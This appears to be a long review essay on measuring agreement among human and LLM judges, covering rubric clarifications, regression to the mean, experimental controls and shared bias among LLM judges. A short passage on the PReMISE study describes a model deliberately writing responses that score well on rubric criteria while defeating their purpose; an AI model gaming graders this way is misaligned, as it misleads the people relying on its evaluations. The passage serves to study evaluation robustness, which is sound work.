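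Collecting more labels for each pair can also reduce noise without any change to the instructions. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority verdict of three labellers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%, close to the 78% expected if all labellers and researchers made independent mistakes at the same rate. Taking a majority would not have helped if the disagreement had come entirely from pairs on which labellers were evenly divided, so much of it seems to have averaged out. But a preference held by one labeller in five would average out in the same way as a mistake made one time in five, so the result doesn't establish which of the two caused the disagreement. The researchers usually preferred to spend their budget on labelling more pairs once each.

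Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested more directly whether high agreement is desirable. They made four training sets of 2,000 pairs each from comparisons in Stiennon and colleagues' data that more than one person had labelled. One set contained the pairs with the highest agreement, one contained those with the lowest, one reproduced the range of agreement in the original data, and one was a random sample. Gooding and Mansoor then trained a reward model on each set.

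The model trained on the full range of agreement was the most accurate on 1,267 other pairs, and the model trained on low-agreement pairs was clearly the least accurate. Gooding and Mansoor argue that labellers tend to agree when one summary is obviously better, so a reward model trained only on such pairs learns to spot superficial faults. In one comparison, all 22 labellers rejected a summary that misdescribed the writer's situation and ended with "Help me please". In another, they split 11–11 between two reasonable summaries of a question about a road trip.

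The advantage did not extend to every aspect of quality. Gooding and Mansoor compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. Scores from the model trained on the full range correlated better with the ratings than those from the high-agreement model for coherence (0.54 against 0.35) and relevance (0.74 against 0.51). For factual consistency, the high-agreement model's scores correlated much better (0.75 against 0.35). A developer whose main concern is invented facts might therefore prefer the high-agreement data.

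They also used each reward model to train a small summarisation model. The full range again gave the best results and low agreement the worst, but they measured this with ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues had found that ROUGE matched labellers' preferences only about 57% of the time for summaries from their early models, and about 50% of the time, or chance level, for summaries from a model trained with human feedback. The accuracy test also has a weakness, because its pairs were a random sample, which favoured training sets with a similar mixture of easy and hard pairs.

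More importantly, the study varied which pairs went into the training data, while revising the guidelines changes the verdicts on the same pairs. Dropping the road-trip pair because labellers were divided would remove a hard case, whereas telling them how to weigh brevity against detail would keep it and might give it a more informative label. The results are a good argument against selecting pairs for high agreement, but they don't show that clearer guidelines make training data worse.

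To test that, researchers would need to have the same pairs labelled under both guidelines, train a reward model on each set of labels, and compare both models' choices with those of the intended users. Testing each model only against labels made under its own guideline would favour whichever guideline produced more predictable labels. For example, a guideline to always prefer the shorter summary would do very well on such a test, even where labellers had no stable preference before reading it.

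## Whether clearer wording causes the rise in agreement

When judges agree more after a clarification, the new wording is only one possible cause. The judges may also have gained practice, remembered their earlier verdicts, talked to each other, or received examples that gave away the answers. The researcher may have asked them to re-judge only the outputs they had disagreed on. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these effects.

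### Practice and memory

Suppose two judges each get 15% of outputs wrong in the first round, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 25.5% of the outputs (2 × 0.15 × 0.85). If practice then lowers each judge's error rate to 10%, they will disagree on 18% in the second round (2 × 0.10 × 0.90), even if the instructions stay the same. A researcher who had clarified the instructions between rounds might attribute the whole drop to the new wording.

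Practice helps less when the judges interpret the task differently, as in the audit case, because it only makes each judge apply their own interpretation more consistently.

Memory can raise or lower agreement. A judge who remembers failing a summary may fail it again to be consistent, which would hide some of the clarification's effect. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a software practitioner who, within a single session, twice marked an output as bad only to match earlier grades. A judge who remembers that an output was difficult may instead take more time over it, which could raise agreement even if the new wording had no effect.

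### Re-judging only the outputs that split

Sending back only the disputed outputs saves work, but disagreement on them will fall if some of the splits were accidental, even if the instructions stay the same. Suppose the same two judges, who each make mistakes 15% of the time, assess 1,000 outputs and split on 255. The researcher returns those 255 with the instructions unchanged. Each judge again has a 15% chance of making a mistake on each output, so they split on about 65 of them. Disagreement on these outputs has fallen from 100% to about 25.5%.

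This is regression to the mean. In the example, the judges disagree on an output only because one of them made a mistake on it and the other didn't, and neither is more likely to make a mistake on that output again than on any other. If they also re-judged the outputs they first agreed on, their agreement on those would fall.

| First round | Outputs | Splits in the second round, same instructions |
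|---|---|---|
| Judges split | 255 | 65 |
| Judges agreed | 745 | 190 |
| All outputs | 1,000 | 255 |

The effect is harder to spot if the researcher combines the new verdicts on the 255 outputs with the old verdicts on the other 745. The overall disagreement rate then appears to fall from 25.5% to 6.5%, even though re-judging all 1,000 outputs would have shown no change.

In practice, some outputs are harder than others, which makes the drop smaller. Let s be the probability that the judges split on a particular output. If that probability is the same in both rounds and the rounds are otherwise independent, then among the outputs that split the first time

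share that split again = average of s² / average of s

If s is the same for every output, this gives the overall split rate, as in the example. If the judges always split on some outputs and never on the rest, it gives 100%, and there is no regression to the mean. If s is 50% for three-tenths of the outputs and 15% for the others, the overall split rate is still 25.5%, but 35.6% of the disputed outputs split again. Disagreement on those outputs therefore falls by nearly two-thirds even without clearer wording.

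If judges still split on 20% of the disputed outputs after a clarification, the researcher should compare that with 25.5% or 35.6%, not 100%. The easiest way to find the right baseline is to have a random half of the disputed outputs judged again under the old instructions.

### Discussion between judges

Teams often clarify a guideline by having the judges talk through their disagreements, so the judges learn things from each other that are never written down. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, provide unusually good evidence of this. SILICON is their procedure for labelling text with LLMs. Three research assistants label a sample using rough definitions, discuss their disagreements, and label the same sample again in a new order until their agreement reaches a target. They then move on to new samples, and stop when they reach the target on the first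 pass.

Finishing on a new sample usefully prevents the assistants from relying on remembered verdicts, but it doesn't separate the effect of the guidelines from that of the discussions. In Cheng and colleagues' outline, the assistants draft the guidelines only after reaching the target, although the accompanying text describes revisions along the way. If the outline is accurate, agreement rose before the guidelines were finished, so the finished version can't have caused the rise.

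Cheng and colleagues then gave the finished guidelines to three other research assistants, who had not helped develop them. Both groups labelled 200 to 300 texts for each of six tasks. The assistants who had developed the guidelines agreed with each other more than the newcomers did on every task. When classifying the intent of customer-service messages, they had an average kappa of 0.61, compared with 0.23 for the newcomers. Both groups had the same wording, so it can't explain the gap. The discussions probably explain much of it, but each group had only three people, so differences in ability or care could matter too.

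The LLMs' labels support the same conclusion. On the intent task, most of the models agreed more with the newcomers than with the developers. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models and the newcomers made similar mistakes because both had only the written guidelines, while the developers could also use unwritten rules. A team that measures agreement only among the people who wrote its guidelines, as Nakamura and colleagues did, may therefore overestimate how well the guidelines will work for anyone else.

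### A randomised comparison of instructions

Giving different instructions to different people avoids many of these problems, because nobody judges anything twice. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 crowdworkers in the UK to three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, in the same order.

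The researchers asked one group whether they personally felt each post was hateful. They asked a second group whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and gave them detailed guidelines and an instruction to set their feelings aside. A control group answered the second question with only a short definition, which said a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group or someone for belonging to one. Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two judges.

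| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Pairs of people given the short definition disagreed on an average of 27.5% of posts, while pairs given the detailed guidelines disagreed on 6.3%. The rise in kappa doesn't seem to come from a change in how often people used each label. Judging by the published figures, the rarer label made up about 20% of verdicts in the first two groups and 17% in the third.

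Practice, memory and discussion can't easily explain these results, because each person took part only once and the groups had the same amount of practice. Regression to the mean can't explain them either. Röttger and colleagues deliberately chose posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, but all the new groups labelled those posts, so any regression should have affected the groups equally. Choosing contested posts does limit how far the results generalise, because detailed guidelines have more room to help on them than on posts that nearly everyone labels the same way.

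The control group was asked about "criteria" instead of personal feelings and was given a short definition, but its members still did not agree. These changes alone therefore do not explain the rise in agreement. The control group also tended to disagree about the same posts as the group that gave personal opinions. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little guidance fall back on their own views, even when the question asks them to apply a standard.

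But the control group doesn't show which part of the detailed instructions helped. Röttger and colleagues included it to account for the length and complexity of the guidelines, yet gave it only a one-sentence definition. People may work more slowly or take the task more seriously after reading a long document, whatever it contains. The detailed guidelines may also have explained how to label particular kinds of post or supplied useful facts. According to the prompts in the paper's appendix, only the people with detailed guidelines were told that the researchers wanted objective judgments. Testing the content itself would require a second long guideline that gave the same general advice but didn't address the disputed cases.

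The experiment is still the strongest evidence here that written instructions can greatly increase agreement among people who have never met. The context that Malaviya and colleagues added affected people much less, perhaps because it described what a user wanted, while the experiment's guidelines told annotators how to classify a post.

### Which edits help

A clarification often combines a new rule with examples, extra background and a different layout, so a rise in agreement doesn't show which change caused it. Huynh and colleagues tested several such edits on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which scored student essays and responses to instructions. The researchers compared these scores with human scores from existing datasets. Only the LLM judges saw the edited versions, although the paper's abstract mentions rubrics presented to both humans and LLM judges.

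They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two judges rank the same texts. It is 1 when the rankings match, 0 when unrelated and −1 when reversed. The table shows results for word choice in argumentative essays and for a checklist of yes-or-no questions about whether a response followed its instructions.

| Task and judge | All criteria in one prompt | One prompt per criterion | One prompt per criterion, with examples and any available context |
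|---|---|---|---|
| Word choice, GPT-4o | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 |
| Word choice, Llama | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Following instructions, GPT-4o | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| Following instructions, Llama | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

The largest gain came from asking the checklist questions one at a time, without changing the wording of the criteria. When the judges answered all the questions together, they leaned heavily towards "yes". A researcher who rewrote the checklist and split it up at the same time could easily credit the new wording with an improvement that came from asking the questions separately.

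Adding examples and context raised GPT-4o's agreement with the human scores on the two other essay topics by a further 0.01 to 0.07, depending on the criterion. The same additions made Llama's scores for word choice significantly worse and had no significant effect on either judge's checklist scores. Huynh and colleagues point out that the essay examples answered the same question as the essay being scored, while the checklist examples came from other tasks and questions. Examples seem to be most useful when they closely resemble the case being judged.

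Adding examples to a rubric can reduce judge error as well as ambiguity, which makes it harder to measure ambiguity. Suppose a rubric requires a report to "cite a relevant policy", and the edited version names three. A judge who understood the original but didn't know any such policies can now recognise them, and will make fewer mistakes even though the original wording wasn't ambiguous.

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested inline examples of this kind in *ResearchRubrics*. Nine experts judged 303 long research reports written by three AI systems, using 2,593 criteria in all. An LLM judge assessed the same reports with different versions of the criteria. The researchers measured its agreement with the experts using macro F1, which averages accuracy across the possible verdicts and is 1 for a perfect match.

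| Reports by | Criteria without examples | Criteria with examples | Criteria expanded by an LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Gemini | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |

These figures are for pass/fail verdicts. When the judge could also answer "partially satisfied", examples raised the scores by 0.025 to 0.036 and expansion lowered them by 0.150 to 0.188. Agreement also depended heavily on the scale. Merging "partially satisfied" with "not satisfied" raised agreement by about 0.16 to 0.22 across the judges tested, with the criteria unchanged.

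Sharma and colleagues conclude that clarity comes from precision rather than elaboration. The gain from examples is consistent but small, and it may come partly from extra knowledge, since the judge's prompt presented the examples as correct answers. The comparison between examples and elaboration is also less direct than it looks, because the LLM that expanded the criteria was told to add examples too, along with definitions, boundary conditions and "any information that may be missing". It wrote one sentence of around 100 words for each criterion.

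Those additions can change what a criterion requires. If the original asks for a discussion of risks and the expanded version asks for legal, financial and environmental risks, a report that covers only two of the three may pass the original and fail the expanded version. The experts' verdicts stayed the same, so an LLM judge that correctly applied the stricter criterion would disagree with them. The drop is a good reason not to let an LLM expand a rubric unchecked, but it doesn't show that longer criteria are less clear.

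Cheng and colleagues' comparison of guidelines has the opposite bias. They had GPT-4o label texts under guidelines taken from earlier research and under newer ones their assistants had developed. With the newer guidelines, its kappa with human labels was 0.1 to 0.5 higher on all six tasks. But those human labels came from the people who had developed the newer guidelines, so an older guideline that defined a category differently would score badly even if GPT-4o applied it perfectly. Cheng and colleagues chose this standard because they wanted to know which guidelines brought the model closer to their preferred definitions. Their results don't show that the older guidelines were more ambiguous.

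They also give a formula for what a rise in agreement with human labels means. For a task with two labels, let R be the model's agreement with the human labels, T its true accuracy and e the error rate of the human labels. If people are equally likely to err in either direction, then

R = (1 − 2e)T + e + J

J is the extra agreement, beyond what their accuracy would produce, from the model and the people tending to choose the same label on the same items. With e at 10% and J at zero, raising accuracy from 80% to 90% raises agreement from 74% to 82%. Raising J by 0.08 would increase agreement just as much with no gain in accuracy.

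Cheng and colleagues expect clearer guidelines to reduce J, since they should prevent shared mistakes. But clearer guidelines could also increase J when the same people write them and supply the labels, because those people's shared quirks can reach the model through the text. The researchers checked J by treating a label as correct when all three assistants agreed on it. Using the best model for each task, they found J close to zero on four of the six tasks. That is somewhat reassuring, but the check can't detect a quirk that all three assistants shared.

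### Criteria drift

Judges can also change their standards without new instructions. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift", which they observed while nine industry practitioners tried a tool for building automatic checks of LLM outputs. The LLM's task was to pick out the names of entities such as companies and people from 100 tweets. The practitioners marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool looked for checks that matched their grades.

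Some practitioners wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't anticipated. Others reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how often this happened, they wanted to pass outputs in which most entities were proper nouns. Another practitioner noticed that the model sometimes wrote "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike", and began to reconsider the rule about hashtags. Several went back and changed earlier grades.

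Shankar and colleagues describe this problem as circular, because people need criteria to grade outputs but work out their criteria by grading. In this small study, each kind of drift appeared in five of the nine practitioners. Each session lasted at most 75 minutes, so criteria might settle with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt this, because the practitioners were adapting their standards to the outputs in front of them, and new outputs could prompt further changes. The study doesn't measure how many verdicts changed or whether drift made different people agree more.

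In a re-judging study, drift in the judges' standards could easily be mistaken for the effect of a clarification. Suppose two judges begin with different ideas about how many jargon terms a summary may contain. After reading 100 jargon-heavy summaries, both may become more tolerant and pass nearly all of them in the second round. Agreement would then rise even with the original instructions. Drift could also lower agreement if only one judge became more tolerant.

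A task author's standards can change during a study, just as the judges' can. If the author writes a clarification after reading the disputed outputs, it may express a view that the author didn't hold when the first judges started work, in which case those judges didn't misunderstand the original intention. A researcher can partly check for this by asking the author to judge a sample of outputs before the first round and again before writing the clarification. Repeating a few early outputs later in the first round would partly check whether the judges' standards changed.

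### A design that separates the causes

To isolate the effect of a clarification, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without it. After a first round under the original instructions, the researcher can randomly assign the judges to three groups for the second round. One group gets the same instructions again, another gets the clarification, and the third gets a control edit, which is a change of the same kind and size made where the researcher found no ambiguity. Han and Kim did something similar with LLM judges by having the same editor model rewrite randomly chosen clauses.

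The researcher also randomly assigns new judges to the same three sets of instructions. Comparing them with the returning judges shows how much judging a second time changes agreement by itself. The table gives invented results for 100 summaries. In the first round, pairs of judges disagreed on 30 of them on average.

| Second-round instructions | Splits, returning judges | Splits, new judges |
|---|---|---|
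| Unchanged | 25 | 30 |
| Control edit | 22 | 27 |
| Clarification | 12 | 16 |

Among returning judges who received the clarification, splits fell from 30 to 12, and the content of the clarification accounts for 10 of the 18 that disappeared. Another 5 would have disappeared with unchanged instructions, through practice, memory or drift. The other 3 disappeared when judges received an edit that addressed no known ambiguity, perhaps because it made them reread the instructions. Without these two comparisons, all 18 might be attributed to clearer wording. Among new judges, the content of the clarification accounts for 11, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on experience with the task.

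The control edit has to match the clarification closely for the comparison to work. If the clarification includes two examples, so should the control, and neither should use an output that the judges will later assess. The researcher can add a group that receives only the rule to find out whether the rule or the examples raised agreement. Judges should not discuss the task between rounds unless every group has the same opportunity.

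All the groups should judge either the full set of outputs or a random sample of it, including outputs on which the first judges agreed. This largely avoids regression to the mean and reveals any new disagreements that the clarification creates. Researchers can still report results for the contested outputs separately, as long as they compare groups that judged the same ones.

With LLM judges, the researcher can rerun the original instructions in fresh calls and doesn't need separate groups of returning and new judges. With people, the full design requires many judges. If each group had only one pair, the 10-split difference between the control edit and the clarification would have a standard error of about 5, even before allowing for differences between pairs. Five pairs in each of the six groups would mean 60 people, as many as Röttger and colleagues recruited, and 9,000 verdicts. A team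 that only wants to know whether the content of its clarification helps could compare the clarification with the control edit using new judges, which would take 20 people and 2,000 verdicts at the same group size.

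## Whether clarified judges are more accurate or share a new bias

Judges who agree more after a clarification may still agree on the wrong verdicts. Han and Kim tested this by comparing five LLM judges with human ratings on three datasets. On one dataset, the judges agreed more after the clarification, but their scores came no closer to those of human experts.

### Rewriting the clauses that divided the judges

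Han and Kim used outputs that people had already rated: 400 news summaries from SummEval, which experts had scored on four qualities; 360 conversational replies from USR Topical-Chat, which annotators had scored on six; and 1,000 HealthBench cases that physicians had judged.

The editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, received each contested clause, the outputs the judges had split on and the judges' reasons, but none of the human ratings. For the control version, it rewrote the same number of clauses, chosen at random from the rest, so each version had 23 rewritten clauses. Before collecting the main verdicts, Han and Kim decided that a rise in alpha would count only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

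The table shows the changes after the editor rewrote the contested clauses, with confidence intervals in brackets. Agreement with people is a rank correlation for the summaries and replies but macro F1 for HealthBench, so the agreement values cannot be compared between datasets.

| Dataset | Alpha, compared with original rubric | Alpha, compared with control | Agreement with people, compared with original rubric |
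|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR Topical-Chat | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646 when the editor rewrote the contested clauses, but was 0.572 in the control version. The choice of clauses therefore mattered, which is good evidence that the judges had been reading the contested ones differently. Agreement with the experts barely changed, from 0.501 to 0.494. The interval for that change includes both a small gain and a slightly larger loss, and Han and Kim did not run an equivalence test, which could have shown that any change was too small to matter.

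Neither of the other datasets met the criterion for alpha. The fall in agreement with physicians on HealthBench looks significant on its own, but not after correction for the study's nine comparisons (p = 0.155). HealthBench was also a weak test of the method because the editor rewrote only 5 of its 34 criteria, which covered 15% of the evaluation cases. Alpha would have had to rise by roughly 0.33 on those cases to rise by 0.05 overall. On USR Topical-Chat, the judges already agreed well on several qualities, so alpha had less room to rise.

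The control version matched people slightly better than the version with rewritten contested clauses on all three datasets, by 0.022 on SummEval, 0.007 on HealthBench and 0.012 on USR Topical-Chat. All three intervals include zero, some only barely. Rewriting the contested clauses may have moved the judges away from the annotators' reading, or the control version may have done better because its clauses came with more examples. Han and Kim attached examples wherever all five judges had agreed on a clear pass and a clear fail, which they had for 16 control clauses and 12 contested ones.

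Comparing the final rubric with the original also combines two changes, because Han and Kim turned each rubric into a list of separate clauses before editing it. On SummEval, the list format alone seems to have lowered both alpha (to 0.556) and agreement with the experts (to 0.480). Compared with the unedited list, rewriting the contested clauses raised alpha by 0.090 and agreement with the experts by 0.014, while rewriting the control clauses raised them by 0.016 and 0.036. The editing may therefore have improved accuracy a little after all, but rewriting the contested clauses, which increased consensus most, improved accuracy less than rewriting the control clauses did.

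All of these results come from one editor, Claude Opus 5.5, which rewrote each clause once. Three of the five judges were Claude models, including Opus 5.5 itself, so the editor may have favoured wording that Claude models interpret consistently. The other two judges were small models from OpenAI and Google. Han and Kim recorded their hypotheses and tests in their own version-control system instead of an outside registry. They changed several settings before the evaluation began, including one of the judges, and list these changes with dates and reasons.

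### What still divided the judges

Han and Kim examined the residual disagreement in three layers: between repeated runs of one judge, between judges from one company, and between judges from different companies. On SummEval, repeated runs became more consistent for three of the five judges but less consistent for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Agreement between judges increased in both of the other layers. The average weighted kappa rose from 0.707 to 0.757 among the three Claude judges and from 0.578 to 0.654 among three small judges from different companies.

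The gap between those two groups narrowed on SummEval but widened on HealthBench and USR Topical-Chat. This gap is hard to interpret because the Claude group includes larger models and Claude Haiku 4.5 belongs to both groups. The layers also don't add up to a total, so they can't show what share of the disagreement comes from each source.

Some mistakes may not appear in any of the layers. In a preliminary check, Han and Kim used a HealthBench criterion that a response fails if it asks the user for more information. They invented a user who says that printed visit summaries are collected at Desk Azure and then asks where to collect one. The bad response asked which desk the user's directory named and what document the user was collecting.

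Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that this response should fail because it included follow-up questions. It then marked the criterion as met, adding that this meant the response "fails the rubric requirement". GPT-6 Luna also passed the response, but it returned only a score, so its reason is unknown.

Han and Kim say their method should find this kind of ambiguity. But if every judge makes the same inversion, there is no disagreement to find, and this criterion was not among the five the method selected on HealthBench. A single invented case can't show how often judges invert such criteria. Researchers could check for the problem by giving the judges a few outputs with obvious verdicts for every negative criterion, including criteria on which the judges agree.

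### How an editor can choose the wrong reading

An editor who rewrites an ambiguous clause must choose one reading. The judges' disagreement shows where the editor must choose, but not which reading the annotators or the task's author intended.

Suppose the rubric for the audit summaries includes the criterion "The summary names the people responsible." This could mean the people who caused the problems or the people who must fix them. The author meant the second, because the managers need to know whom to call. Of 100 summaries, 40 name both groups, 20 name neither, 25 name only the people who caused the problems, and 15 name only those who must fix them.

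Three of the five judges look for the people at fault, and the other two look for the people who must fix things. The judges make no other mistakes, so they split three to two on the 40 summaries that name only one group.

| | Original clause | Editor chooses "at fault" | Editor chooses "must fix" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries on which the judges split | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Average judge's accuracy | 76% | 60% | 100% |
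| Accuracy of the majority verdict | 60% | 60% | 100% |

The judges agree perfectly after either edit, so their agreement can't show which edit was right. An editor that looks at the judges' reasons may well choose "at fault", because three of the five judges based their reasons on that reading. All five judges would then agree, but the majority verdict would still be wrong. A similar process could explain Han and Kim's result on SummEval, where they compared the experts' ratings with the average of the five judges' scores. If the edits mostly moved individual judges closer to the panel's existing average, that average would hardly change.

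The result has other possible explanations. The contested clauses may have had little effect on the experts' overall scores, or the editor may have chosen the right reading for some clauses and the wrong one for others. To check, Han and Kim would have to find out how the experts read each clause. They suggest using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, then consulting the original annotation instructions or a small set of human labels to decide how to rewrite them. In the example, asking the author one question would be enough.

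### Consensus among LLM judges

LLM judges may interpret a task the same way even before anyone clarifies the instructions or rubric. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from three people and five LLMs, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, for 1,182 AI answers in Indian languages about health, finance and everyday life. The table gives the average correlation between the scores of different pairs of judges.

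| Quality | Two people | Two LLM judges | One LLM judge and one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |

On hallucinations and linguistic acceptability, the LLM judges agreed with each other about as well as people agreed with each other. But agreement between an LLM judge and a person was only 66% as high as agreement between two people on hallucinations, and 58% as high on linguistic acceptability. A team that looked only at agreement among its LLM judges would have missed this gap.

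On task quality, the figure was 88%. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to judges being able to verify whether an answer meets the requirements of its task, whereas the researchers consider the other two qualities subjective. Their explanation rests on only one verifiable quality. Calling hallucination subjective is also questionable, since there is often a definite answer to whether a response invents a fact. The difficulty of checking facts in eight languages may explain the gap equally well.

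Using more judges helps only with mistakes they do not share. Suppose that each judge's scores have a correlation r with a reference and a correlation c with the scores of every other judge, and that the scores are equally spread out. The average score of k judges then has

correlation with the reference = r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c)

As the panel grows, this correlation approaches r/√c. For hallucinations, r, the correlation between one LLM judge and the average of two people, is about 0.29, and c is 0.349. The formula gives 0.42 for five judges, close to the 0.41 that Mukherjee and colleagues' figures imply, and approaches 0.49 as more judges are added. A third person has a correlation of 0.44 with the same average, and a very large panel of people would reach about 0.73.

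Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no panel of such LLM judges, however large, would match even one person on hallucinations or linguistic acceptability. This seems too pessimistic for hallucinations. They assumed that each additional judge adds a constant fraction of the previous improvement, but under the formula the improvements shrink more slowly, so a large enough panel would overtake one person. The gap between 0.49 and 0.73 still supports their main point that the LLM judges share something that people do not.

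The formula also shows how a clarification can make a panel worse. If it raises the correlation between judges from 0.35 to 0.45 without making any of them agree more with people, the limit falls from 0.49 to 0.43. Each judge is as accurate as before, but the judges share more of their mistakes, so fewer mistakes cancel out. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* did not test clarifications, so this is a prediction from its figures.

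### Other ways a clarification can add bias

An edit can influence judges through its wording as well as its meaning. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a classifier to predict an LLM judge's verdicts from the text of each criterion, without showing it the response. On HealthBench, the classifier's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria, was 80–88%, where chance is 50%. Words such as "fail" and "not" were more common in criteria that the judge marked as unmet, and these criteria were longer on average. If the wording itself caused the verdicts, a clarification that added several exceptions would lower every judge's pass rate and might also raise agreement among them.

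However, some criteria are harder to meet than others. A weak model will more often give a wrong drug dose than an impolite answer, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criteria. Bagaria and colleagues therefore also tested whether the judge's verdicts changed with the response. For 493 criteria, they generated one response meant to meet the criterion and another meant to violate it. The judge gave both responses the right verdict in only 38% of the pairs. It got both wrong in 18% and gave both the same verdict in 44%, so about 60% of its individual verdicts were correct.

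Bagaria and colleagues then kept the responses fixed and had a model reverse the criteria, which they inspected to make sure the meaning had changed. The verdict changed as expected for 17% of responses by one model and 32% of those by another. In most cases, the judge failed the response under both versions. They take this as evidence that the judge was not following the criterion, but a response can correctly fail both versions. If the original requires the right dose and the reversed version requires a wrong one, a response that gives no dose meets neither.

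All these tests used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, as the judge, so stronger judges may do much better. Researchers can still use the method in a re-judging study by reversing a clarification's meaning while keeping its length and style. If the judges give the same verdicts under both versions, they probably weren't applying the rule.

Examples in task instructions can add bias. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets that test language understanding. On average, about 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared a word pattern, and the same pattern appeared in about 61% of the items that crowdworkers then wrote. In one set of questions about how long events last, every example used "How long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions. When workers on two of the datasets got no examples, the patterns were much less common.

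These workers were writing questions rather than judging outputs, but examples could influence a judge in a similar way. If both failing summaries in a rubric happen to be long, a judge may start to fail long summaries that meet every criterion. However, copying a phrase is easier than copying the reason behind a verdict, and no published experiment seems to measure how examples bias judges in this way. One could test for this bias by giving two groups of judges the same rule with different examples and comparing their verdicts on other outputs.

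Han and Kim's method can reinforce a shared bias because it takes its examples from outputs on which all five judges agreed. If the judges share a mistake, the editor can attach it to the clause as a model answer, and the judges will then probably make the mistake more consistently.

A clarification can also replace something important with something easy to check, as with Nakamura and colleagues' keyword count. Suppose "the summary helps managers decide what to do" becomes "the summary lists at least three recommendations." Judges will agree more because the new clause is easier to apply consistently, but they will pass a summary with three vague recommendations and fail one with a single decisive recommendation. Even if the rubric keeps both clauses, the countable one may determine which summary wins, because judges rarely disagree about it.

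Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) tested a related risk in *PReMISE*, a method for building and repairing rubrics. They had one model write responses meant to score well on a criterion while defeating its purpose, and a second model check whether each attempt succeeded. Against *PReMISE*'s initial rubrics, 46.4% of attempts succeeded, compared with about 30% against another method's rubrics. Roy and colleagues suggest that specific criteria gave the attacking model a clearer target. The true rates may be lower, since people confirmed only 73% of the cases the checking model marked as successful. The study did not test whether a judge gives too much weight to easy clauses when responses aren't written to exploit them.

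Another danger is that a clarification changes the kind of question a judge answers. For example, it might replace "Is this summary misleading?", which requires an overall assessment, with the factual question "Does this summary leave out a high-risk finding?" A judge could answer yes to the factual question but still think the summary isn't misleading, for instance because the company has already fixed the problem. If the researcher records every yes as "misleading", the labels will include verdicts the judge never gave.

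This mistake is easy to miss because the judges may agree very well on the factual question. A researcher can check for it by asking one group the original question and another group the factual one about the same outputs, then comparing how often each group says yes. In Röttger and colleagues' hate-speech experiment, people who gave personal opinions and people who applied a one-sentence definition used the labels about equally often. But such a short definition leaves most of the judgment to the individual, so a list of factual questions might have produced a larger difference.

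Several of these effects could help explain why ties nearly vanished and the preferred models changed when Malaviya and colleagues gave LLM judges a list of the user's needs. The judges may have learned from the list what mattered, or they may have given more weight than people did to items they could count.

### Revising the rubric against human labels

The obvious remedy is to use human labels when choosing the edits. Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) tried this in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*. The task was to mark the names of diseases, chemicals and other entities in biomedical abstracts, which is more clear-cut than judging AI outputs. An LLM labelled ten documents using the existing guidelines, and the researchers compared its labels with the official ones. A model then wrote an explanation of the most common type of error, turned it into a general rule with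 exceptions, and added the rule to the guidelines. The cycle repeated until the labels on those ten documents stopped improving.

On 100 other documents, the revised guidelines raised the F1 score by 0.01 to 0.03 across three datasets and three LLMs. F1 combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of correct names that the model marked. The gains were statistically significant on every dataset for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not for DeepSeek. The original guidelines had helped much more, raising F1 on one disease dataset by 0.23 to 0.27 compared with a short prompt, so they already contained most of the conventions.

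The LLM had been missing names of types of disease when they appeared in lists of a patient's symptoms, so one added rule required it to mark each item. These errors fell from seven to one on the ten documents, but the LLM also began to mark some phrases that it should have left alone. Ten documents contain few such phrases, so the model that wrote the rule had little evidence of where the rule would cause mistakes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that ten documents may be too few for stable improvements.

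Roy and colleagues used human preferences to select criteria rather than rewrite them. They extracted candidate criteria from 1,000 pairs of responses in each of four preference datasets, then kept those on which people's preferred response usually scored higher. Many pairs differ in length, for example, but if people prefer the longer response only about half the time, length is little help in judging which response is better. On 3,000 other pairs per dataset, this selection raised the judges' average accuracy in predicting people's choices from 65.0% to 68.6%.

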